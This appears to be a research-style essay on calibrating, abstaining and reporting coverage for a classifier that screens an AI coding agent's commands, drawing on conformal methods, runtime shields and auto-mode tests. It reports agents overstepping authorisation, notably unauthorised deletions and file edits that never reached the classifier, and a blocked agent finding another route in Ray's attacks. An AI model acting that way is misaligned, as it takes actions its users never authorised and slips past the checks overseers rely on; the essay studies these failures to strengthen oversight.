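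The theorem concerns numerical outcomes, but a similar limit applies to yes-or-no labels. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) proves a lower bound on the width of ranges for the probability of a "yes" given the input, and this bound doesn't shrink as the sample grows. A set of labels is uninformative if it contains both "harmless" and "harmful". *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes such trivial sets as a consequence of requiring strict conditional coverage.

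These results assume that no exact input has a positive probability of recurring. Commands often recur, so the company could in principle certify one exact command from its own past runs. But an action includes the state of the system, and two projects rarely have identical files, so exact actions recur much less often than their text does.

The company can still get separate guarantees for a limited number of groups, such as remote deletions and package installations, if it defines them before calibration and has labelled examples for each. It can get further guarantees by making assumptions about how outcomes vary between similar inputs, but it can't use the logs to confirm those assumptions for excluded commands.

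### Adjusting the threshold in use

Online methods drop exchangeability altogether and adjust the threshold as outcomes come in. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a rule of this kind to control how cautiously an agent chooses its actions. If $\lambda_t$ is the level of caution at step $t$ and $\ell_t$ is the loss observed after the agent acts, the next level is

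$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\eta = 1$, a harmful step raises the level by 0.99 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so 99 harmless steps cancel one harmful one. In the long run, the average loss is at most $\alpha$ even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that a high enough level of caution eventually prevents harm. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rates of unwanted outcomes closely matched their targets.

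Excluded commands are a problem because the loss has to come from the action the agent actually took. A blocked command does no harm, so it counts as a harmless step and lowers the level of caution, whether or not the block was necessary. A long run of justified blocks would therefore make the system more lenient until it allowed something harmful. To count false blocks as losses too, the company would need to know what the blocked commands would have done. The guarantee is also an average over time, so it does not protect against a first deletion that destroys the only copy of the invoices. A delayed or remote effect that the recorder misses would count as no loss.

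*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a system that learns with missing feedback. The system answers a question if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". Users tell it only whether an answer it gave was right. Each answer provides information about many thresholds, since every threshold at or below the system's confidence would have produced the same answer. In theory, the system therefore learns about as fast as if it could see the result for every threshold.

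An abstention also provides information about several thresholds, but only those that would have abstained too. It doesn't show whether the withheld answer was correct. The system gets this information for similar questions by picking its threshold partly at random, so that it sometimes answers when a stricter threshold would have abstained. In a quiz, this leads to an occasional wrong answer, but with `kubectl delete` it could destroy the company's invoices.

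## When the classifier should abstain

A classifier that can abstain may refer a command such as `kubectl delete namespace billing` to a person instead of labeling it. The standard rule compares the burden of asking with the expected loss from a mistake, calculated from the classifier's own probability of harm. Nobody has tested that probability for commands the sandbox excludes, so the company also needs rules based on how much evidence it has about a command.

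### Chow's rule

The rule takes its name from Chow, who studied abstention in character recognition in the 1950s. Write $p$ for the probability that an action is harmful, $C_{\text{miss}}$ for the cost of allowing a harmful action, $C_{\text{block}}$ for the cost of blocking a harmless one, and $c$ for the cost of abstaining. The expected costs are

$$\text{allow: } p\,C_{\text{miss}} \qquad \text{block: } (1-p)\,C_{\text{block}} \qquad \text{abstain: } c$$

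Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmful, and let $c$, $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{block}}$ be the losses from abstaining, allowing a harmful action and blocking a safe one. To minimize expected loss, the classifier should allow the action if $p$ is below $c/C_{\text{miss}}$, block it if $p$ is above $1 - c/C_{\text{block}}$, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simplest case, where either mistake has a loss of 1. If abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the classifier decides only when $p$ is below 20% or above 80%. It doesn't need the exact probability, because it would block the action at either 88% or 96%.

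Losses can also differ between actions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the loss from abstaining vary from case to case, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for any kind of loss: abstain when the expected loss from the verdict is at least $c$. Suppose the company would lose 1,000 hours of work if the invoices were lost, one hour from a false block, and six minutes from asking an engineer. The classifier should then allow the billing command only if the probability of harm is below 0.01%, and block it only if the probability is above 90%. For a folder that takes a minute to rebuild, allowing the deletion loses at most a minute, so a six-minute review is never worthwhile.

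*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. An error in the probability changes the decision only if it moves the score across a threshold, so it matters little for common commands. But the threshold for the billing command is so low that the company would need about 30,000 harmless runs, and no harmful ones, to be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below it.

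### Confidence scores for unfamiliar commands

If the classifier scores the billing command at 0.005% because it resembles `kubectl get`, Chow's rule allows it. If the true probability is 40%, allowing the command saves six minutes of review but has an expected loss of 400 hours. The rule would trigger a review only if the score were uncertain, but classifiers are often confident about inputs unlike their training data.

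*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi et al., 2026) tested several confidence signals on simulated robot arms. The software generated several candidate movements by adding random noise to one movement, picked the best, and abstained if even that one looked unsafe. A movement counted as a violation mainly if it used too much force. The robot's own confidence and the disagreement between candidates barely correlated with violations (−0.05 and −0.01), but had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise added. A predictor trained on labelled violations did better, with a correlation of −0.38 with violations.

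The trained predictor was less reliable on tasks missing from its training data. When Singh and colleagues trained it on seven tasks and tested it on three others, the median violation rates on those three were 5.2% to 9.4%, against an intended limit of 5%. When training included the three tasks, the rates were 4.3% to 6.1%. The tasks involved simulated movements, not shell commands, but the results show that an abstention rule can become less reliable on kinds of action missing from its training data.

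### Regions defined by evidence

The company can instead define an abstention region, a set of actions on which the classifier must not decide, whatever score it gives them. Four kinds of evidence help draw the region's boundary.

One signal for abstaining is the distance between a new command and the labelled ones. The measure has to reflect effects, because `kubectl delete` and `kubectl get` share most of their text, but the first deletes resources and the second only reads them. Comparing commands by action and target would separate the two.

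A minimum number of labelled outcomes in each stratum is easier to check. At 95% confidence, ten harmless runs are still compatible with a harm rate of 26%, while 100 rule out rates above about 3%. But the runs must not have passed through a filter that depends on information the classifier doesn't have. The company's 705 labelled runs of `rm -rf data` would satisfy most minimums, although an engineer had already stopped nearly all the harmful runs. Only runs permitted at random should count towards the minimum.

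The company can also require certain facts about the system before the classifier may decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two such checks. The classifier now receives the project's status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard uncommitted changes. Software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code.

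Finally, the company can list irreversible effects, such as erasing the only copy of a database. This requires no labelled outcomes, but somebody has to think of each effect and recognise which commands could cause it.

### Checking the facts before asking a person

Missing facts are often easy to obtain. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes that an agent keep a list of the plausible states of the system and act only if the action is safe in all of them. Otherwise, the agent looks for a harmless check that would rule some of them out. In the paper's example, an agent's stored notes describe a folder as disposable, but the folder's name may since have become a link to shared results. Checking for a link and looking up the owner resolves the uncertainty, whereas asking the user "are you sure?" may not. For the billing command, the plausible states include world A, where deletion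 erases the invoices, and world B, where they survive. Reading the cluster's storage settings would show which is true.

Akewar and Ranjan compared several rules in a simulator:

| Rule | Episodes with an unsafe action | Episodes passed on without acting |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible state | 41.2% | 0% |
| Abstain if the leading states have similar scores | 19.2% | 32.7% |
| Act only if safe in every plausible state | 2.5% | 52.8% |
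| The same, with up to two checks | 2.6% | 0% |

In simulation, abstaining when scores were close, a form of abstaining on low confidence, still left many unsafe actions. Allowing an action only if it was safe in every plausible state prevented most of them. Adding checks removed the need to abstain and took an average of about half a check per episode. Real systems would do worse, because the simulator always had a suitable check and the true state was always on the list of possible states. If the list omits the true state with probability $\beta$, and the method wrongly discards it with probability at most $\alpha$ when it is listed, the chance of an unsafe action can be as high as $\beta + (1-\beta)\alpha$. With $\beta = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, that is 14.5%.

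### Four commands

The company could combine these rules in a short procedure:

1. Look up the facts on which the verdict depends, by reading files and settings or by running the command in a disposable copy. Abstain if an important fact is still unknown.
2. Block the command if it does something the company never allows, such as reading credentials and contacting an unknown address.
3. Abstain if the command could have an effect on the irreversible list.
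4. Abstain if its stratum has fewer than 100 suitable labelled outcomes, or if it is too unlike the commands in that stratum.
5. Otherwise, apply Chow's rule to the classifier's score.

| Command | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl get pods` | only displays information; 3,000 harmless runs in the logs | allow at step 5 |
| `make clean && make` in workspace B | the Makefile deletes only build files; 200 harmless runs in similar workspaces | allow at step 5 |
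| `python3 scripts/check-deps.py` | in a disposable copy, it reads `.env` and tries to contact three outside addresses | block at step 2 |
| `kubectl delete namespace billing` | no labelled runs; the storage settings are readable | abstain at step 3 in world A, or at step 4 in world B |

In workspace A, `make clean && make` would stop at step 3 because the Makefile there deletes the project's history. The classifier would abstain on the billing command even in world B, where the invoices survive, because the company has never observed such a deletion and may have overlooked another effect, such as an interruption for customers.

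If Anthropic's rough estimate is right and about 0.8% of actions are irreversible, step 3 would produce about 80 questions for every 10,000 actions, many of them about harmless emails. To reduce that number, the company could exempt an effect when the user has explicitly asked for it and named the target.

### Assuming the worst about missing records

This procedure judges one command at a time, but harm can also come from a sequence of commands. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, limit the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm at any point in a task. Their software, called a shield, sits between the agent and its tools and permits only certain actions in each situation. It always permits the agent to halt, which hands control to a person.

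Engineers choose a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has permission to write. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, which replaces the full history of the session. Engineers also sort tool calls into a fixed set of action types and list the abstract states that each action could lead to. They then use the logs to estimate how often each outcome follows.

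The number of records for an action can depend on its outcomes. For example, an agent might repeat a command until it fails and then avoid it. Standard error margins don't account for this. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a required count, $n_0$, for each pair of state and action before anyone looks at the data, and use only the first $n_0$ outcomes. For logs that already exist, they recommend other statistical methods or setting some data aside.

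If a pair meets its count, the method considers every set of outcome probabilities within a distance $\beta$ of the observed frequencies, where

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of listed outcomes, $R$ is the number of pairs with uncertain outcomes, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that any of the margins is wrong. An outcome that never occurred in the records can have a probability of up to $\beta/2$. If a pair misses its count, the method allows any probabilities at all over the listed outcomes. With two outcomes, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the worst cases are:

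| Required count | Highest probability of an outcome that never occurred |
|---|---|
| 400, met | 10.2% |
| 4,000, met | 3.2% |
| 40,000, met | 1.0% |
| Any count, missed | 100% |

The method then works backwards from the end of the task. Write $\bar V_k(s)$ for the highest possible probability of harm from state $s$ with $k$ steps left. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 once the agent has halted. In any other state it is 0 when no steps remain, and before that

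$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a}\,\max_{q}\,\sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

The first maximum is over the actions the shield permits, and the second is over the outcome probabilities consistent with the data and the list. If the result at the start of the task is above the company's limit, the software forbids one more action in one state and recalculates. The formula assumes the worst choice of permitted actions, so the limit holds for any agent, and the company can change the agent's language model without repeating the calculation.

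### A hazard absent from the logs

Baheri and Wei tested the method in a small simulated file system, where the agent had to obtain confirmation and then write a file in a production directory. The agent could cause harm in two ways. It could use `chmod`, which changes permissions, to open the production directory before confirmation and then write or delete there, or it could delete files elsewhere and then send data out. The logs came from 4,000 sessions with a competent agent that did neither, so they contained no examples of harm.

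From the same logs, Baheri and Wei built shields by several rules and tested each against an agent that tried to do harm:

| Rule | Estimated risk | Harm by the hostile agent | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid pairs with fewer than 10 records | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Worst case for missed counts | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

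The first rule gave unseen hazards a probability of zero and estimated safety as perfect, although the hostile agent did harm every time. A simple minimum-count rule was safe but forbade most of the 96 pairs, including many that could do no damage. The worst-case rule forbade only about four pairs, because it can permit an action without records if none of the action's listed outcomes leads towards harm. The competent agent completed 99% of its tasks under every rule.

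Baheri and Wei state that this guarantee fails if the engineers leave a possible outcome off their list. Suppose an engineer lists two outcomes for the billing command, "the call fails" and "the system stops but its data remain". The worst case covers only those two, so in world A the shield could permit the command and report no risk of losing the invoices. Listing every abstract state as a possible outcome is always safe but widens the error margins. This doesn't help if none of the yes-or-no facts records whether the invoices exist, because no abstract state then represents their loss. The engineers therefore still have to know about the hazard, even though the logs no longer need to contain it.

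The chosen facts must also capture everything in the session's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei check this by testing whether outcomes still depend on the previous state. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test found a problem in four of the seven pairs it could examine. The test can examine only pairs that appear often enough in the logs, so it provides no evidence about excluded actions.

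Baheri and Wei also ran the same shield with a scripted agent and with three small language models, each model at two randomness settings. They ran 150 sessions per setup. Without the shield, between 0% and 84.7% of a setup's sessions ended in harm, and with it, none of the 1,050 sessions did. Blocking sometimes helped the agent succeed. One model kept changing permissions before it had confirmation. When the shield refused and asked again, the model went back for the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. Baheri and Wei wrote the test environment, which had six tools and a known set of hazards.

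### Joint risk and selective risk

A classifier that abstains has two error rates, which are easy to confuse. Joint risk is the share of all actions on which the classifier decides and is wrong. Selective risk is the share of wrong verdicts among the actions on which it decides:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{joint risk}}{\text{decision coverage}}$$

If the classifier decides on 2,000 of 10,000 actions and gets 100 wrong, its joint risk is 1%. Its decision coverage is 20%, so its selective risk is 5%. A company could keep reporting a joint risk of 1% while the classifier abstained more often and its remaining verdicts got worse.

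Singh and colleagues' robot study mixes up selective risk and joint risk. Their theorem limits selective risk, the rate of violations among the movements that the robot executes. But their rule for setting the threshold counts movements that were both executed and in violation, then divides by all the calibration cases, including those where the robot abstained. That rule controls joint risk, as does the standard conformal argument in their proof. With a 5% joint limit and their decision coverage of 78%, selective risk could be as high as 6.4%. It was lower in the simulations, with a median of 2.7%, and stayed within 5% in 86% of random splits of the data, which is a good result but not one the proof guarantees.

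The text-to-SQL guarantee that Liu, Qiao and colleagues examined also limits joint risk, since abstentions count as zero loss. A user who has just received an answer, or an engineer whose agent has just run a command, probably cares more about selective risk, which is measured only over the cases where the system did not abstain.

### How much abstention a limit requires

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower bound on abstention. Write $\mu$ for the error rate if the classifier never abstained and $\alpha$ for the limit on selective risk. If $\mu$ is above $\alpha$, the classifier must abstain on at least

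$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the actions. To see why, let $d$ be the decision coverage. Errors among the decided actions make up at most $\alpha d$ of the total, and abstentions can remove at most $1-d$. So $\mu \le \alpha d + 1 - d$, and solving for $1-d$ gives the bound. More data or a better classifier score can't get around it, although a classifier that makes fewer errors lowers $\mu$.

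In the earlier example of 10,000 actions with 100 hard cases, allowing everything gives 139 errors, or 1.39%. For a 1% limit, the lower bound on abstention is 0.39%, or about 39 actions, provided each abstention falls on a harmful action. Abstaining on the whole hard stratum uses 100 abstentions and leaves 99 errors among 9,900 decisions, which is 1%. The other 61 or so abstentions are needed because the classifier can't tell which hard actions are harmful. If the limit has to hold for the hard stratum separately, the classifier must abstain on at least 39% of it.

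Kotte's examples are language models that extract information, answer questions and classify text. For finding names in news articles with an error limit of 10%, the minimum abstention rate was 15.6% for the largest model and 35.6% for the smallest. When Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another where $\mu$ exceeded the limit, the error rate was above the limit in 14 of 16 cases. For excluded commands, the company doesn't know $\mu$, which could be anything up to 100%, so it can't use the bound to work out how much abstention is enough.

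### Guarantees for arbitrary new commands

A classifier that may abstain as often as necessary can be guaranteed to make few errors on commands from any source. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a method that uses labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from actual use. The company has both if it logs the commands that its rules remove.

The method first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, then searches for a second one that agrees with it on those examples but disagrees on many of the unlabelled ones. Where the two disagree, the labels don't determine which is right, so the method abstains. It repeats the search until it finds no more large disagreements. The billing command is a natural candidate for abstention, because a classifier that fits world A and one that fits world B agree on every logged command.

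With enough examples, the method limits the sum of two rates to a small $\varepsilon$: the rate of abstention on actions like the training data, and the joint risk on actions from use. It makes no such promise about abstention in use, where the limit is

$$\text{abstention in use} \le \text{abstention on training data} + \text{TV}$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any group of actions. If 2% of the actions in use lie outside the support and the rest match the logs, the classifier abstains on at most $\varepsilon$ plus 2% of actions. If the two sources have no actions in common, the distance is 1 and the classifier may abstain on everything.

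The proof assumes that one rule from a limited family gives the correct label in both sources. If a command's effects depend on the state, no rule can always label it correctly from its text alone, so the input would have to include the state. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if even the best rule has a small error rate $\eta$, no method can guarantee errors and abstentions much below $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is on the order of 10% when $\eta$ is 1%. When they trained a version of the method on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of cases, it abstained mostly on the capitals.

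### Where abstentions go

An abstention only helps if whoever receives it makes a better decision than the classifier would. Software can try the command in a disposable copy of the environment and undo it, or the agent can look for another way. In Anthropic's Claude Code, auto mode gives the agent the reason for each block, and the agent tries something else. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software turns to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

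The company may want a person to decide about the billing command, but people are poor at spotting danger in a stream of routine prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, without running that command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

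| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, they stopped 6, also about 5%.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this test. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. The dangerous commands were obvious ones, on which a classifier should do well. An engineer reviewing one deletion from their own company's billing system would probably be more careful. Still, the gap is large enough that the company shouldn't treat a click on "approve" as a reliable check.

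Chow's rule assumes a fixed cost for abstaining, but an unreliable reviewer adds the cost of the reviewer's mistakes. Using the earlier costs and a 40% probability that the billing command destroys the invoices, and assuming that the reviewer never blocks a harmless command, the expected losses are:

| Decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Allow | 400 hours |
| Ask a reviewer who stops 13.6% of harmful commands | 346 hours |
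| Ask a reviewer who stops 99% | 4.1 hours |
| Block | 0.6 hours |

With these figures, asking is better than blocking only if the reviewer stops about 99.9% of harmful commands. The company might therefore block commands with the most damaging effects by default and require the user to run them by hand. Anthropic does this for sending code or secrets to outside destinations, which auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve.

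Asking more often also has a downside. Auto mode's classifier has a quick first stage that flags suspicious actions and a slower second stage that can clear them. In Anthropic's tests from March, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager ones. Adding the second stage lowered the false-block rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic could have auto mode ask a person whenever the second stage clears an action that the first had flagged. People would then get about 810 questions for every 10,000 ordinary actions. They would have a chance to stop about five of the 52 overeager actions, but would stop fewer than one if they did as badly as the paid testers.

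Asking better questions might help more than asking more questions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows whether they meant that, so asking them could get a useful answer. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests, although they reject plans for many reasons besides safety. For the billing command, the company could show the engineer the cluster's storage settings and the date of the last backup, and ask whether to erase the invoices.

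## Measuring and reporting coverage

When the classifier allows a command, the people who rely on it need to know whether any evidence supports that kind of decision. The company could publish a coverage report, a table that lists its evidence separately for each stratum. A claim of "95% coverage" doesn't help these users, because it could refer to the data, the decisions or a conformal guarantee.

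### One row per stratum

Each row combines a kind of action, a kind of effect and a state of the system, such as remote deletions that erase data on a production cluster. The columns are:

- **Proposed in use:** all the actions the agent proposed, including those that a rule removed or that never reached the classifier.
- **Executed for training:** the actions that ran and left a record.
- **Source of labels:** observed effects, a simulated service, expert judgement or nothing.
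- **Harmful examples:** labelled harmful actions that the company kept out of training and uses only for testing.
- **Misses:** how many of those examples the classifier allowed, with a 95% interval for the miss rate.
- **Abstentions:** how many of the proposed actions the classifier passed on.
- **Smallest certifiable risk:** the lowest limit on the miss rate that the company could claim with 95% confidence, if it set the threshold strictly enough to catch every harmful example.

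All the figures in this example are invented:

| Stratum | Proposed in use | Executed for training | Source of labels | Harmful examples | Misses (interval) | Abstentions | Smallest certifiable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits; local changes; old versions saved | 5,200 | 52,000 | observed effects | 40 | 2 (1.4%–16.5%) | 10 | 7.2% |
| Tests and builds; local changes; no network | 3,900 | 40,000 | observed effects | 120 | 6 (2.3%–10.5%) | 70 | 2.5% |
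| Package installations; outside code runs; approved sites only | 480 | 2,400 | observed effects | 60 | 9 (8.1%–26.1%) | 40 | 4.9% |
| Folder deletions; data loss; no backup | 300 | 1,000 | disposable copies | 300 | 0 (0%–1.0%) | 90 | 1.0% |
| Uploads; data leaves the machine; open network | 90 | 600 | simulated service | 50 | 5 (4.3%–21.4%) | 60 | 5.8% |
| Remote deletions; data loss; production cluster | 30 | 0 | none | 0 | none tested (0%–100%) | 30 | 100% |

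The last row may be the most useful one. The agent proposed 30 remote deletions, the company has no evidence about any of them, and the classifier abstained on all 30. A zero in the abstentions column would have meant that the classifier decided all 30 cases without evidence.

If the table didn't separate results by kind of action, the company could report that its classifier decides on 97% of actions and misses 3.9% of harmful ones (22 of 570). Both figures would be accurate, but more than half of the harmful examples are folder deletions, which are easy to produce in disposable copies. Suppose that 100 harmful actions in use consist of 20 edits, 20 tests or builds, 30 installations and 10 of each kind in the last three rows. At the rates in the table, the classifier would miss seven or eight of them, about twice the 3.9% rate.

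Weighting each stratum by its size in use can correct a pooled figure, but the result may be imprecise. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gives an example from a classifier of the security rules that developers write for Claude Code. Two people labelled 60 rules from each of three strata. Each labelled rule counted for about 63 rules in one stratum and only 2.4 in another. By one estimate, the classifier found 67% of the relevant rules, with an interval from 52% to 87%. The company would have the same difficulty if it looked for misses in actual use. Engineers would have to search the actions the classifier allowed, which are nearly all the actions, so each labelled action would carry a large weight.

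In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues set a precedent for breaking results down this way when they proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. They recommended separate test results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, because an overall figure can hide poor performance on some of them. A coverage report applies the same idea to actions and also states where the labels came from.

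*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proposes a minimum standard for reports on checks that act before a tool call runs. Developers would state what policy and information the check uses, its miss and false-block rates at the chosen threshold, the population behind any guarantee, and whether the agent can see that the check blocked it. Visibility matters because a block changes what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 attacks on an office agent with and without a strict check. 34 attacks succeeded only without the check, but 5 succeeded only with it, after a block had led the agent to act differently. A company should therefore recount the actions proposed in use whenever it changes the classifier.

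### The rule of three

The classifier missed none of the 300 harmful folder deletions, yet the interval in that row extends to 1%. If the true miss rate is $r$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent examples is $(1-r)^n$. The highest miss rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

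Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no misses in 300 examples, the limit is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples with no misses. The last column of the report uses the exact formula instead of this approximation.

A company that sets a risk limit too low for its number of examples to support can end up with a classifier that blocks everything, as Ray's tests show. Ray had 23 language models score 35 harmful and 97 harmless instructions, then used a conformal method on half of the instructions to set each model's threshold. With a 5% limit on the miss rate, every threshold blocked everything, because 17 or 18 harmful examples are too few. Ray also tried three looser limits, for a total of 92 combinations of model and limit. The method blocked everything in 24 of them. In another 42, the measured miss rate was within the limit, but the upper end of its interval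 exceeded it. In the remaining 26, the data supported the limit and the method did not block every action.

The formula also requires independent examples. If the company had made its 300 deletions by changing the folder names in ten scripts, it would have closer to ten independent examples, for which the limit is 26%.

In a test Anthropic commissioned, the upper bound on the attack success rate depends heavily on whether the attempts were independent. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios and ran each ten times against Claude Code with auto mode on. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.4%. But repeated runs of one scenario are probably much alike, and counting only the 72 scenarios gives a bound of about 4%. The test also provides very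 little evidence about the classifier, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with auto mode off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

### Risk–coverage curves

A classifier that can abstain has a different error rate at each level of caution, and a risk–coverage curve plots these rates. The company sorts actions by the classifier's confidence in its verdicts, then lets it decide on the most confident 10%, then 20%, and so on. At each point it plots selective risk, the share of those verdicts that are wrong, against decision coverage. Ray cites El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 work as part of the modern study of this trade-off. If confidence is a good guide to accuracy, the curve starts near zero and rises to the overall error rate at 100% coverage.

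A curve drawn only from permitted actions can make a classifier look far better than it is. In the earlier example, the agent proposed 10,000 commands, of which 9,624 ran and the sandbox blocked 376. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 48 of the commands that ran and 188 of the blocked ones, and is often confident about blocked commands because they resemble harmless ones. At its strictest threshold, it decides on 5,000 of the commands that ran, with 5 errors, and on 200 of the blocked ones, with 80 errors.

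| Decision coverage | Selective risk, permitted actions | Selective risk, all proposed actions | Range if the blocked outcomes are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1%–3.9% |
| 83% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.2%–3.8% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.5%–4.2% |

The curve for permitted actions understates the risk about fivefold at full coverage and sixteenfold at the strictest threshold. It also exaggerates how much a stricter threshold helps. Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest cuts the risk by four-fifths on permitted actions, but only by about a third on all proposed actions.

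In practice, the company doesn't know the outcomes of the blocked commands, so it can't draw the full curve. It could publish the range in the last column as a band, or it could require the classifier to abstain on every kind of command that the sandbox always blocks. If abstention covered all 376 commands, only the errors among permitted actions would remain, but the curve would end at 96% decision coverage.

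Selective risk also combines misses with false blocks, so it can look good, as accuracy can, even when the classifier misses every harmful command. The company should therefore publish the miss rate and false-block rate at its chosen threshold alongside the curve.

### Six miss rates for auto mode

Published results for Claude Code's auto mode show how much a miss rate depends on the stratum. Anthropic ran or commissioned most of the tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests.

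| Test (2026) | Dangerous actions | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4%–7.3% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research (August) | not published | 7% | unknown |
| Obvious commands shown to paid testers (August) | 1,053 | 11% | 9%–13% |
| Real overeager actions (March) | 52 | 17% | 9%–30% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier saw (April) | 91 | 70.3% | 60%–79% |
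| Ambiguous requests, all actions (April) | 142 | 81.0% | 73.8%–87.4% |

Ji and colleagues calculated the last interval to account for similarity between actions in the same session. The other intervals are calculated as if every action were independent, so they may be too narrow.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those 52 actions came from real sessions. It published the rate without a count. The interval in the table is based on nine misses, the only count out of 52 that rounds to 17%. But no whole number of misses out of 52 gives the 6.6% that Anthropic reports for the classifier's first stage, so the published rates may be averages over several runs.

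The false-block rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls, so its interval is about a quarter of a percentage point wide, compared with 20 points for the miss rate. Anthropic explains that the set of overeager actions is small "because it requires Claude attempting something dangerous in a real session, captured and labeled".

How Anthropic collected those 52 actions also biases the set. An employee had refused each action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may well be harder for a classifier to recognise, in which case 17% understates the miss rate. Fifty-two cases are also too few to fill many rows of a coverage report. Auto mode has more than twenty default blocking rules, which leaves fewer than three cases per rule on average. Even if the classifier caught all three cases for a rule, its miss rate on that rule could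 still be as high as 63%.

### What the stress test measured

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests that an engineer might make, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". In each request, the user authorised actions on certain targets, and the test environment also contained similar targets that the agent was supposed to leave alone. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many targets they seemed to cover, and whether they concerned a low-risk environment or a high-risk one such as production. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised.

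| Task | Unauthorised actions | File edits the classifier never saw | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 32 | 2 | 17 (53%) |
| Delete stored files | 84 | 49 | 78 (93%) |
| Delete code branches | 22 | 0 | 17 (77%) |
| Restart services | 4 | 0 | 3 (75%) |

Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check, so 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it often edited the file listing the test environment's jobs or stored files. These edits made 51 unauthorised changes that the classifier could not stop.

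The 36.8% depends heavily on how Ji and colleagues built the environment. On most real systems, editing a list in the project folder wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage. But some companies control their servers through files in a project, where an edit can have the same effect as a command. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it checked, so the unchecked edits explain only part of the result.

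Ji and colleagues warn against directly comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's figure estimates the share of dangerous actions that get past the classifier when the agent oversteps in ordinary work and someone notices. Ji and colleagues' figure estimates the share of unauthorised changes that get through when the request is ambiguous and a wrong target sits next to the right one. They also counted any change to an unauthorised target as unsafe, however little damage it did.

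A company that uses auto mode could combine the miss rates if it knew its own mix of dangerous actions. If a tenth were like those in the stress test and the rest were like Anthropic's 52, the combined miss rate would be about 23%. If half were like those in the stress test, it would be 49%.

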